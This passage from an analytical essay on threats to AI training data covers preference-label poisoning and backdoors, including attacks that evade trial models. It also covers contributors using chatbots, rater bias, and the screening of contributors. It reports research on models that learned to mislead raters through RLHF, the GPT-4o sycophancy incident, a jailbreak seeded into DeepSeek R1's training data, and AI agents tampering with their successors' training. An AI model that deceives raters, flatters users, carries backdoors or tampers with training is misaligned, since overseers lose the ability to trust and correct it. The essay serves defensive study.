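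A developer that tests a suspicious batch by training a trial model on it may therefore find nothing, even though the same batch would plant a backdoor in the real training run. The attacker doesn't need to supply the clean data, because honest contributors doing the same task will. However, these results all come from small models, the misalignment result is modest, and the effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

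### Does a larger dataset protect the developer?

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) gave a theoretical analysis of an attacker who adds new preference pairs to a clean dataset to make the trained model behave like a target model of the attacker's choosing. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose a training method that resists reversed labels. They read the earlier result as showing that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the clean data. This seems to offer some comfort about attacks that add data, but they cite it as a reason to consider flipping labels more practical.

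The mathematics doesn't quite support that reading. The figures that grow with the clean data are upper bounds, meaning numbers of pairs that are enough for the attack to work. An attacker might succeed with far fewer. The number that the attacker cannot do without is a lower bound, which for DPO has this form:

pairs needed ≥ A − size of the clean dataset

Here A grows with the distance between the attacker's target and the starting model. If A is 1,000 and the clean dataset has 100,000 pairs, the lower bound on the number of pairs the attacker needs is −99,000, which doesn't rule out an attack of any size. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes uninformative when the clean dataset is large.

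The theory is also compatible with the finding that 250 documents suffice, because the two attackers have different goals. Every clean example works against an attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour in general. But if the attacker wants only a single hidden behaviour behind a rare trigger, clean examples that never contain the trigger do little to remove that behaviour. A large dataset therefore probably protects better against a general shift in the model's values than against a backdoor.

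### How much work an attack would take

Poisoning 0.5% of a dataset sounds cheap. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, that is 500 labels, which would take 25 hours for a contributor who labels 20 comparisons an hour. The median worker in the American union survey would earn $375 for those hours.

This assumes that the adversary receives the 500 most damaging comparisons. Shi and colleagues could pick theirs from the whole dataset, but a contributor who labels 500 random pairs out of 100,000 should expect to see only two or three of those 500 (500 × 0.5% = 2.5). To be sure of seeing them all, the contributor would have to label the whole dataset, which at the same speed would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. An adversary could still flip the most damaging pairs they did receive, so the harm one person can do probably lies between that of the random flips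 and that of the chosen flips in the table.

The calculation also assumes that nobody notices the dishonest labels and that each one decides the result of its comparison. If three people rate every comparison and the majority decides, one dishonest rater changes the result only when the other two disagree. A corrupt vendor faces neither obstacle, because it handles every label it delivers. It can pick the most damaging pairs and change the final answer regardless of what its raters chose.

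It is also unclear how the effort grows with the dataset. If an attack's success depends on the share of bad labels, poisoning a million comparisons takes 5,000 flips and 250 hours. If it depends on the number, as Souly and colleagues found, 500 flips might still be enough. But they tested documents and demonstrations, so their result may not hold for preference labels.

The percentages probably don't carry over to a frontier developer. Most of the experiments used one dataset and one stage of training, and their models were small by current standards. A frontier developer combines work from several vendors with model-written labels and answers, trains in several stages, and tests the result before release. An adversary would know little about that mixture. But Souly and colleagues cite evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would help the attacker. The gap between random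 and chosen errors seems more likely to persist at larger scale, because it follows from how preference training averages over many people's choices.

### Who might try it

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, because they have strategic reasons to interfere with a rival's AI, plenty of money, and a record of sabotaging other critical technologies. They rate insiders as moderately likely, whether recruited by a foreign intelligence service or motivated by ideology or a grievance. They give terrorist groups a similar chance of trying but a lower chance of succeeding, because these groups can manage little more than crude poisoning of public data. They also list misaligned AI agents, which might tamper with the training of their successors. They rank ordinary criminals low because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort.

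This ranking is based on a judgement about motives and abilities, not a count of attempts. It is plausible for states, partly because the deterrence that works on someone faking tasks for money may not work on someone whose government is paying or threatening them. It is less clear where contributors belong in the ranking. Banerjee and Aarne use "insiders" to mean employees with access to a company's systems. Most contributors have no such access, but they do supply the company's data. A state would probably find it easier to get someone onto a crowdwork platform than into a developer's training team, but the person on the platform might control only labels.

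Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously than data from the web. They reason that companies know strangers try to poison the web, but may underestimate the risk from the people who supply their private data. They offer no measurements or examples. Developers do check contributors' work, and under the contracts Lambert describes they throw out part of the early batches. Vendors also have people review individual tasks, which would be impossible for trillions of words of web text. But those checks look for poor work, and a competent adversary's examples may be well written and correct. The claim is therefore more convincing if it means that developers rarely check this data for malice, rather than that they rarely check it at all.

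Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case as evidence that such attacks already happen. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. He acted alone and without special access, but through the web rather than as a paid contributor. Souly and colleagues name infiltrated contractors as a possible route into fine-tuning data, but say researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less. Public cases would be a poor guide to how often contributors attempt such attacks, because a successful backdoor doesn't show up in testing and a developer that finds one has little reason to announce it.

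## Opportunists and honest contributors who push the model the wrong way

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor who has worked on models for several AI companies and admitted to sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose to damage the training. At other times, the contractor paid no attention and chose at random. They weren't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

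Raters who vote for the answer they think is worse do twice as much damage as raters who choose at random, whatever percentage of careful raters prefers each answer. Suppose 70% of careful raters would prefer answer A. If a tenth of all raters choose at random, A wins 68% of the time. If that tenth votes for the answer they think is worse, A wins 66% of the time.

An opportunist is a contributor who deceives the developer for pay, for example by guessing or pasting in a chatbot's answer, and does not care what happens to the model. A developer that divides contributors into enemies and honest workers has no category for them. An honest but misaligned contributor works in good faith, but their judgement, values or working conditions push the model away from what the developer intends.

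| Contributor | Intent | Usual effect on the data | What might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate adversary | To damage, subvert or steal | A few well-chosen errors | Less access; penalties may not matter |
| Opportunist | To be paid for work they didn't do | Random errors, or one chatbot's opinions | A higher chance of being caught |
| Honest but misaligned contributor | To do the job well | Errors shared with people in the same position | More time, clearer instructions, a different mix of people |

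A contributor's intent is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Thousands of well-meaning contributors can shift a model's behaviour if they all prefer the same wrong thing, whereas a clumsy saboteur may have no effect.

### Spam at Scale AI and chatbots at OpenAI

Opportunists overran Bulba Experts, a Scale AI project that was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI, according to former contractors and internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained. Landymore summarises the Inc. report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the project with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models. Many got paid anyway because Scale could not catch them all, and some of those it caught came back using a VPN to hide their location. A former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers at once from the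 team that assigned contributors to projects.

Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. Scale could still have received a great deal of spam. The dispute is about how much of it reached Google. Landymore gives no figure for that, so any effect on Google's models is speculation.

Scale's memos also called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban takes work away from honest people in those countries, while spammers can get around it with a VPN. Stigler's reasoning about punishing innocent people implies that the ban also weakens deterrence.

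By 2026, contractors on OpenAI's projects were losing work for using AI tools. Cox interviewed three of them and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that some projects have more than 10,000 contractors. One interviewee said that people use AI "all the time" and that it is the surest way to be thrown off a project. Another had used it and shared a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed a little boost and had felt no joy in the job. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Cox does not report how many people were removed.

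Scale advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a program meant to recognise chatbot text, but the instructions for reviewers on OpenAI's work forbid such programs as unreliable. Those reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern. Warning signs include repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and very fast work. Reviewers must not tell contributors what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

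Because of that secrecy, a contributor wrongly accused for writing polished prose quickly can't answer the accusation, since nobody will explain its grounds. Vendors do make such mistakes. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Scale left spreadsheets open to the public that labelled some named contractors as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned".

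### How common is chatbot use?

Researchers have mostly measured chatbot use among people who do surveys and small writing tasks, and their results vary widely. *Crowd workers widely use LLMs for text production* (2023) estimated the rate at 33% to 46% for a summarising task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), split 720 workers among nine versions of the task. Asking workers not to use chatbots, and showing the text as an image so they couldn't copy it, significantly reduced the rate.

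For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged people who admitted using a chatbot, or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Everyone on both platforms had an approval rate above 98% for past work, so a good record did little to predict who would use a chatbot.

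Speed was also a poor signal. The flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although chance could explain the difference. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of chatbot use fell to at least 27.5%. But people who couldn't easily cheat with a chatbot apparently found other ways to avoid the work, as 29.4% of that group gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

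Other evidence suggests lower rates. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, so it had an interest in the result. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing had noticed chatbot use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed it.

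None of these studies measured people who train commercial models. A closer case appears in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where experts compared research plans written by AI. The researchers caught one annotator using a chatbot in the pilot, then added hidden white text to the instructions to trip up any chatbot given a copy. One case doesn't show how common this is, and the rate of chatbot use can differ tenfold between two platforms, so a developer needs to measure it at each vendor.

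Chatbot answers can also do more damage than random ones. Random guesses partly cancel out, but if three raters paste the same comparison into the same chatbot, their matching answers look like a consensus. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected chatbot answers resembled one another more than the human ones did, and 11% of them asked drone operators to delete people's data, compared with about 30% of the human answers.

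### Tired and hurried raters

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) sorts the problems of human feedback into tractable and fundamental ones. Better practice can reduce the tractable problems, which include carelessness, harmful opinions and malicious raters. The fundamental problems include tasks too hard for people to judge, models that can mislead raters, and the difficulty of representing a diverse society with one reward model. Replacing a careless rater may help, but if a model has misled a rater, it will probably mislead the replacement too.

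Fatigue and time pressure are mostly tractable problems. In the Communications Workers of America survey of American data workers, more than half of those given time estimates for their tasks felt that the estimates were often too short to do the work accurately.

Tired annotators may start applying the same label without thinking. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people as they labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the later batches, where long runs became more common. The trend was clear for only two of the three people and is weak evidence about AI training in general. Still, a vendor could easily look for the same pattern in its own records.

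In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that strain might push many raters in the same direction. For example, people who spend their days reading distressing material might all start to favour answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of unrelated mistakes by tired raters, but it would not correct a shared shift. If the shift moved support for an answer from 70% to 65%, a million labels would give a very precise estimate of 65%. Agreement between raters would not reveal the problem because they would all have moved together. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators rather than people who compare chatbot answers.

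### Confident and flattering answers

Raters can reward the wrong answer even when they are rested and have every reason to be accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with 35 people recruited on Upwork and ten computing students. The Upwork group had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, given a model's argument for one of them. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it. Each group judged answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning.

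Training made the answers more convincing but barely more correct. On the reading task, with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, raters approved 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. Their overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than chance. On the programming task, raters' approval rate for wrong answers rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

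The raters on the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so their interests were well aligned with the researchers'. Neither a background check nor a stricter contract would have helped. The models were small and are now old. More time would probably have helped the raters, but commercial raters work under time limits too.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can mislead raters in a similar way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people in existing preference datasets were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. They also cite a later analysis by Shapira and colleagues that shows how training can amplify such a preference.

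The effect can be large even when the preference is slight. Suppose that raters choose the flattering one of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that amounts to a score gap of 0.2. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by:

e^(score gap ÷ β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the odds of flattery are multiplied by about 7.4, so a model that flattered users half the time at the start would end up doing so 88% of the time. A rater who contributed to this would look normal, because they would have chosen the flattering answer only slightly more than half the time.

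In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

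The users who clicked thumbs-up were honestly reporting what they liked. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and so did a small trial with users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and had not explicitly told them to look for it. OpenAI relied on the favourable results, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release. Cox reports that contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations now check whether the answers are too sycophantic. That should help with obvious flattery, but these raters may still miss flattery they find persuasive themselves.

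### Different values and unclear instructions

People can also disagree because they want different things from a model. Casper and colleagues note that about half of the raters in one OpenAI project were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic reported that 68% of its group was white. Neither group is wrong to have its own views on religion, family or politics, but a reward model trained on its choices will spread those views to users everywhere.

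Unclear instructions can produce the same pattern of labels without any difference in values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so showing them the same item twice would not reveal the misunderstanding. The developer would have to ask what they thought the word meant. Training should settle such questions, but 87% of the American workers in the union survey said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

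Clear instructions can mislead raters too. Casper and colleagues mention that raters who have to pick text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers. Such answers commit to nothing, so they break no rules. The developer may then blame the raters for a model that refuses too much, even though they followed the instructions.

### Three raters with the same disagreement rate

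Suppose Ruth, Tomas and Dina each label 500 comparisons, and each disagrees with the consensus on 60 of them, or 12%. That rate is unremarkable. If every rater disagreed with the consensus independently at that rate, any two would agree about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), slightly above the 63% to 77% that Casper and colleagues cite from published projects.

Ruth's disagreements are scattered across every subject and favour no particular kind of answer. She may have been tired, or the comparisons may have been too close to call. If she contradicts herself when shown some of the items again, she probably had no firm preference. This doesn't prove she is honest, because an adversary could hide a few damaging labels among dozens of ordinary slips. Shi and colleagues found that reversing half a percent of the labels in a dataset, or two or three in every 500, did serious harm.

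All of Tomas's disagreements concern contested political questions. If 100 of his comparisons were political, he rejected the consensus on 60% of those and on none of the rest, so carelessness is unlikely. The pattern suggests that he has different political values from the other raters, or that he reads an instruction such as "be balanced" differently. It doesn't show that he is the biased one, since the other raters may share a political leaning, and it doesn't rule out that he is working for a party or a government. A second group of raters with more varied politics would at least show whether his choices are unusual outside this pool.

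All 60 of Dina's disagreements with the consensus favour one company. Random slips would go against the company about half the time, so chance can't explain this pattern. She may own its shares or be taking its money. But she may also use its products and know something the other raters don't, or the consensus may be unfair to the company. The developer could ask about her ties and give her new comparisons with the company's name removed. If her preference disappears, the name was probably influencing her, but the test wouldn't show whether the reason was a bribe or brand loyalty.

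Asking her to explain the labels may not settle it either. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), researchers secretly swapped some of the choices participants had made between unfamiliar texts, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. If people can't reliably recognise their own choices, their explanations of old labels are weak evidence.

A developer needs to be even more careful with patterns weaker than Dina's when searching for them among many people. If one in 1,000 honest raters shows a pattern by chance, a search through 10,000 raters will flag about ten innocent people.

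### Should developers remove raters who disagree?

Removing the raters who disagree most can remove minority views from the data. Suppose a pool of 100 raters is split 80 to 20 on a tenth of the items, and everyone makes mistakes on 5% of items. Members of the majority will differ from the consensus about 5% of the time, and members of the minority about 14%, although they are just as careful. A rule that removes anyone above 12% would exclude nearly all of the minority. On the disputed items, support for the majority's answer would rise from 77% to 95%, and the reward model would learn that hardly anyone disagrees. The developer would also see agreement between raters improve, and might mistake that for better quality.

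Selecting raters who agree with the developer may already have biased some models. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI chose raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, and that researchers later found ChatGPT models more politically biased after RLHF, though the cause is unclear. Discarding disagreement can also reduce accuracy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Davani and colleagues, who showed that models that preserve individual annotators' perspectives can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks.

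Some disagreement in ratings is just error, and keeping erroneous ratings doesn't protect anyone's values. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor as 100 out of 100 for harm, and a reworded version as 0.

But removing inconsistent raters also changes the result. In one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Nobody has shown that this filtering produces a better model. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't easily screen such raters out in advance.

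Whether a disagreement counts as error depends on what the developer wants from its raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, in which case the developer can overrule them whenever it likes. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no such authority, because it would require a random or representative group and a developer that had agreed to follow the group's decisions.

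By this reasoning, a developer can discard Tomas's label if he gets the date of an election wrong. But if the purpose was to learn what the public thinks, it can't discard his label on whether a joke about a politician is offensive just because he is outnumbered. Coyne recommends asking about facts and opinions separately, so that each can have its own rules. This would also help with security. If a developer tolerates disagreement, an adversary like Dina can describe paid-for labels as her sincere opinion. This is harder if she has to answer a separate question about whether each statement about the company is true.

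## Screening people before they get access

A developer can study a rater's pattern of disagreements only after the rater has seen its prompts and added labels to its data. Screening happens earlier, when the developer or vendor knows little about applicants beyond what they choose to reveal. The screener has to answer four separate questions.

| Question | Usual test | Whom it can catch | Who can still pass |
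|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the person they claim to be? | Identity check | Banned contributors who return under another name; impostors | Anyone who uses their own name |
| Can they do the work? | Skill test, interview, proof of a degree | Incompetent people; opportunists who invent expertise | A skilled adversary; an opportunist who makes an effort only on the test |
| Whom else do they serve? | Declaration of interests | Honest people with a conflict of interest | Anyone willing to lie |
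| Have they done harm before? | Background check | People with a record of fraud or theft | First-time offenders; people whose records are out of reach |

A physician who consults for a drug company could pass checks of her identity, expertise and criminal record. Only a declaration of interests would reveal the conflict.

### What developers and vendors ask for

OpenAI's early screening concentrated on skill. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how the company chose about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts, but these tests didn't check whom they worked for. The researchers looked for people whose labels matched their own about 75% of the time and whose replies averaged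 6 out of 7.

The contractors who passed the screening test weren't more consistent, either. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with about 77% for a second group who hadn't taken it. The test may still have selected people who were better at handling delicate material, which was its main purpose.

Vendors now recruit on a much larger scale and leave much of the selection to software. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes video interviews in which an AI avatar assesses the applicant's technical knowledge, but it also treats cadence, enunciation and pacing as signs of logical thinking. This may favour a fluent speaker over a better mathematician. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the interview picks the right people. Rejected applicants with PhDs told others online that they could see no pattern in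 the results.

Formal requirements do little if nobody checks them. A former manager on Scale AI's Google project, quoted by Landymore, said that clients asked for people with particular degrees, but nobody verified the degrees or ran background checks. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, the FBI advises employers to confirm degrees and past jobs directly with the institutions concerned.

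Identity checks seem to have become stricter. In an older article reposted on Seenthis, a Kenyan who joined the vendor Appen at 16 recalls that many teenagers signed up with their parents' documents. Toloka, another platform, asked for a photo ID only when it suspected a violation. Scale AI's platform Outlier now says every contributor must verify their identity before seeing any work.

Declarations of interests are harder to arrange, because contributors often don't know who the client is. The vendor does know, so it could ask applicants to list their employers, clients and large shareholdings, then check the list for the client without revealing the client's name. It would need to do this again for each project, sometimes with little time. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese account of the former journalist Katya's work for Mercor, the company offered her a second project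 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

Background checks miss the many risks that leave no record. ARLIS (2021), a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, summarised a discussion among vetting specialists, who noted that private companies may not be able to see arrest records that are open to the government. They also observed that people don't join an organisation to betray it, and that trust decays over time. Impostors are an exception, but if the specialists are right about most insiders, a check at the start will miss people who develop a grievance later.

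A criminal record can also be a poor guide to how someone will behave. The specialists cited a Harvard study of non-violent felons whom the US Army had admitted under waivers. On average, these soldiers did better than their peers on measures such as medals and promotions. The finding suggests that a vendor should look at the person and the offence before rejecting someone, though it doesn't show that records are useless, because the army had chosen whom to admit.

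### The market in verified accounts

An identity check fails when a real person lends or sells their name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, describes a trade in verified accounts, most often on Outlier. The platform pays local rates, so an American or European account is worth far more than a Kenyan or Indian one.

The reporters followed a Facebook advertisement to a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. Posing as a man in Spain, they met "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number and wanted to open an Outlier account in their character's name. He claimed to get ten false accounts ready for work each day. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier's system prompted them for a photo ID. They also tried to buy an account from "Rehan", who said he had one that paid $35 an hour. He asked for $70, then $30 more, then $50 more.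 They stopped after paying $100 and never received an account.

In a second experiment, the reporters posed as a Romanian account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. A man in India offered to sell them an Indian account for $25. The others they spoke to were Kenyans looking for work, and all said they could hide their location. One showed them a Canadian account he had used the previous week and said its owner let him keep half the pay. Another sent images of his work on an Italian account. A third complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out how it had identified them.

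Bird and Schepers asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said the company uses several layers of fraud detection, promptly investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

The investigation doesn't show how many rented accounts exist, and Rehan's behaviour suggests that some sellers have nothing to sell. The images from working accounts are better evidence that the trade is real. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that Outlier catches some of it. The market is also easy to find. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it.

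Both the worker and the account's owner have good reason to take part. At 40% of $35 an hour, the worker would earn $14 an hour, more than ten times what the Sama worker in Nairobi made, and the owner would earn $21 an hour without doing the work. The worker may also be careful and well qualified, but the developer can no longer answer any of its four questions, because the skill test, the declaration and the background check may all describe the account's owner.

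### North Korean workers under other people's names

Governments can exploit the same weakness. North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs under false identities and takes most of their pay. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate that these schemes earn the country $800 million a year. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) describes workers who use deepfakes and invented identities to get hired. Others prefer a real person's identity. A man named Raney, who dealt with the recruiters, told Fortune (2025) that they wanted to use his identity to get past background checks.

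Ordinary hiring procedures stop most of these applications. *People, Process, Personas*, research by the security company Nisos, traced more than 170,000 applications to one group of 22 operatives between December 2024 and September 2025. The operatives received 76 job offers, which is only about one for every 2,200 applications but more than three per operative.

The evidence on AI companies mostly concerns software jobs. Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, linked more than 130 false identities to over 6,500 job interviews. They saw a marked rise in interviews at AI-focused organisations from mid-2023, but think the applicants were probably just following the growth in vacancies. They estimate that at most 10% of the applicants reached a second interview.

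The evidence from data work itself is thin. The clearest case is Mercor, the subject of Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026). According to the Serbian report *Skandal u srcu AI revolucije* (Kurir), several former employees said there had been suspicions that people linked to North Korea used false identities to get onto projects for large clients. Some candidates apparently had several people help them during video interviews. Mercor then tightened its procedures and brought in outside identity-checking companies, which greatly reduced the number of suspicious applications but did not end the problem. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone poisoned data.

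A North Korean contributor who only wants wages behaves like an opportunist but may do the work well. Unlike an ordinary opportunist, this contributor has a government that can later demand something else. Conant and Tilley report cases in which such workers stole data or tried to extort the companies that hired them.

The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning with allied governments, lists signs that work platforms can look for, including several accounts opened with one identity document, a payment account in a different name, and implausibly long working hours. The alert treats a combination of signs as grounds for suspicion, not proof. A family sharing one account or a Kenyan renting an account from a Canadian could show some of the same signs.

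### Why most of the people a screen flags are innocent

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a vendor and ten of them are deliberate adversaries. The vendor's screen catches 90% of adversaries and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag nine of the ten adversaries, but also about 500 of the 9,990 innocent applicants. Only about 1.8% of the people flagged are adversaries, and one adversary gets through.

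Although the screen is right about 95% of the time, it flags far more innocent applicants than adversaries, because innocent applicants outnumber adversaries by 999 to 1. For half the flags to be correct, the vendor would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%.

The same screen works much better against common misconduct:

| Among 10,000 applicants | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Missed |
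|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deliberate adversaries | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 1 |
| 1,000 opportunists | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 |

A vendor might reasonably reject people for failing a test aimed at opportunists, but treat failing a test for adversaries only as a reason to review them further. The adversary test still has some value, because only about one in 9,500 of the people who pass it is an adversary, compared with one in 1,000 of those who applied.

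A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the vendor puts the 509 people who failed the first check through another with the same error rates, and rejects only those who fail both. It would reject about 33 people, eight of them adversaries, and would miss about two adversaries in total instead of one. If both checks rely on the same documents, the gain may disappear. For example, both could miss someone using a real person's passport and flag an honest immigrant whose name has two spellings.

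Wrongly flagged people can lose a lot of money. If the vendor rejected all 500 innocent applicants, and each would have earned $2,000 a month, they would lose $1 million a month in total. Existing workers can also lose money they have already earned. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work* reports that, according to a workers' group, at least dozens of people suddenly lost access to Mechanical Turk, and some could not reach their earnings.

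Business Insider reported that Scale AI's list of "mistakenly banned" contractors held nearly 1,000 names. Nobody has published the number of people Scale banned correctly, so we can't calculate an error rate from the list, which also includes only the mistakes Scale noticed. If Scale had wrongly flagged 5% of the more than 700,000 graduates it claims to have, it would have made about 35,000 mistakes. Its checks may have been far more accurate than that, or it may have found only a few of its errors.

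### Excluding people by country

Vendors sometimes replace individual checks with a rule about where people live, as Scale AI did in memos during its trouble with spam. In March 2024, Scale's platform Remotasks shut down in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. According to a report in the magazine Rest of World, relayed by the journalist Jon Gold, a spokesperson gave "enhanced security protocols" as the reason, and many workers found out only when they tried to log in.

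A vendor may ban applicants from some countries because it receives more spam from them or finds their documents harder to verify. A country ban is easy to apply and needs no investigation of individuals. But it is a very inaccurate screen, even when adversaries are much more common in the excluded countries. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and ten are adversaries, and that 2,000 of the applicants, including five of the adversaries, live in the excluded countries. Adversaries would then be four times as common there as elsewhere. The ban would turn away 1,995 innocent people to stop five adversaries, so only 0.25% of the people it excluded would be adversaries. It would not affect the other five adversaries.

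The ban might not stop the first five either. North Korean workers claim to come from somewhere else, so a rule based on stated nationality mainly excludes people who state theirs truthfully. Bans may also increase the trade in accounts. Many of the people offering to work on others' accounts were Kenyan, and AlgorithmWatch suggests this is because Remotasks had employed many people in Kenya before it left. A vendor that could once have checked these workers' identities may now be employing them under other people's names.

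The closure also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers document their own working conditions, published an account of workers who could not withdraw their earnings. The payment company froze their accounts, saying they had obtained the money improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. Remotasks then permanently closed their work accounts.

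How much legal protection such workers have depends on where they live and how the vendor hires them. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by national origin, but it doesn't protect independent contractors or foreign citizens working abroad. Section 1981, another American law, forbids racial discrimination in contracts generally and could protect a contractor in the United States if a vendor used a country ban as a pretext for excluding an ethnic group. Britain's Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race. The European Union's Race Equality Directive covers access to self-employment, but not differences in treatment based on nationality.

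For InstructGPT, OpenAI wanted a group of contractors who could recognise offensive speech about many different communities. Ouyang and colleagues write that it could not select contractors by demographic criteria for legal reasons, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. Vendors could similarly screen for security risks by asking about the specific fact that worries them, such as whether an applicant works for a government.

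Sanctions law, though, requires vendors to exclude some people because of the state they work for, even if their labels are good. In its alert, the FBI warns that paying North Korean IT workers may be illegal in the United States, Japan and South Korea, among other countries. That duty is a reason to check identities more carefully, but it doesn't justify banning Kenyans.

### When deeper checks are worth their cost

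Every check costs money, and every false alarm costs someone a job. A check is worth using when the harm it prevents exceeds both:

share of adversaries × share caught × harm each would do > cost of the check + share wrongly rejected × cost of a wrongful rejection

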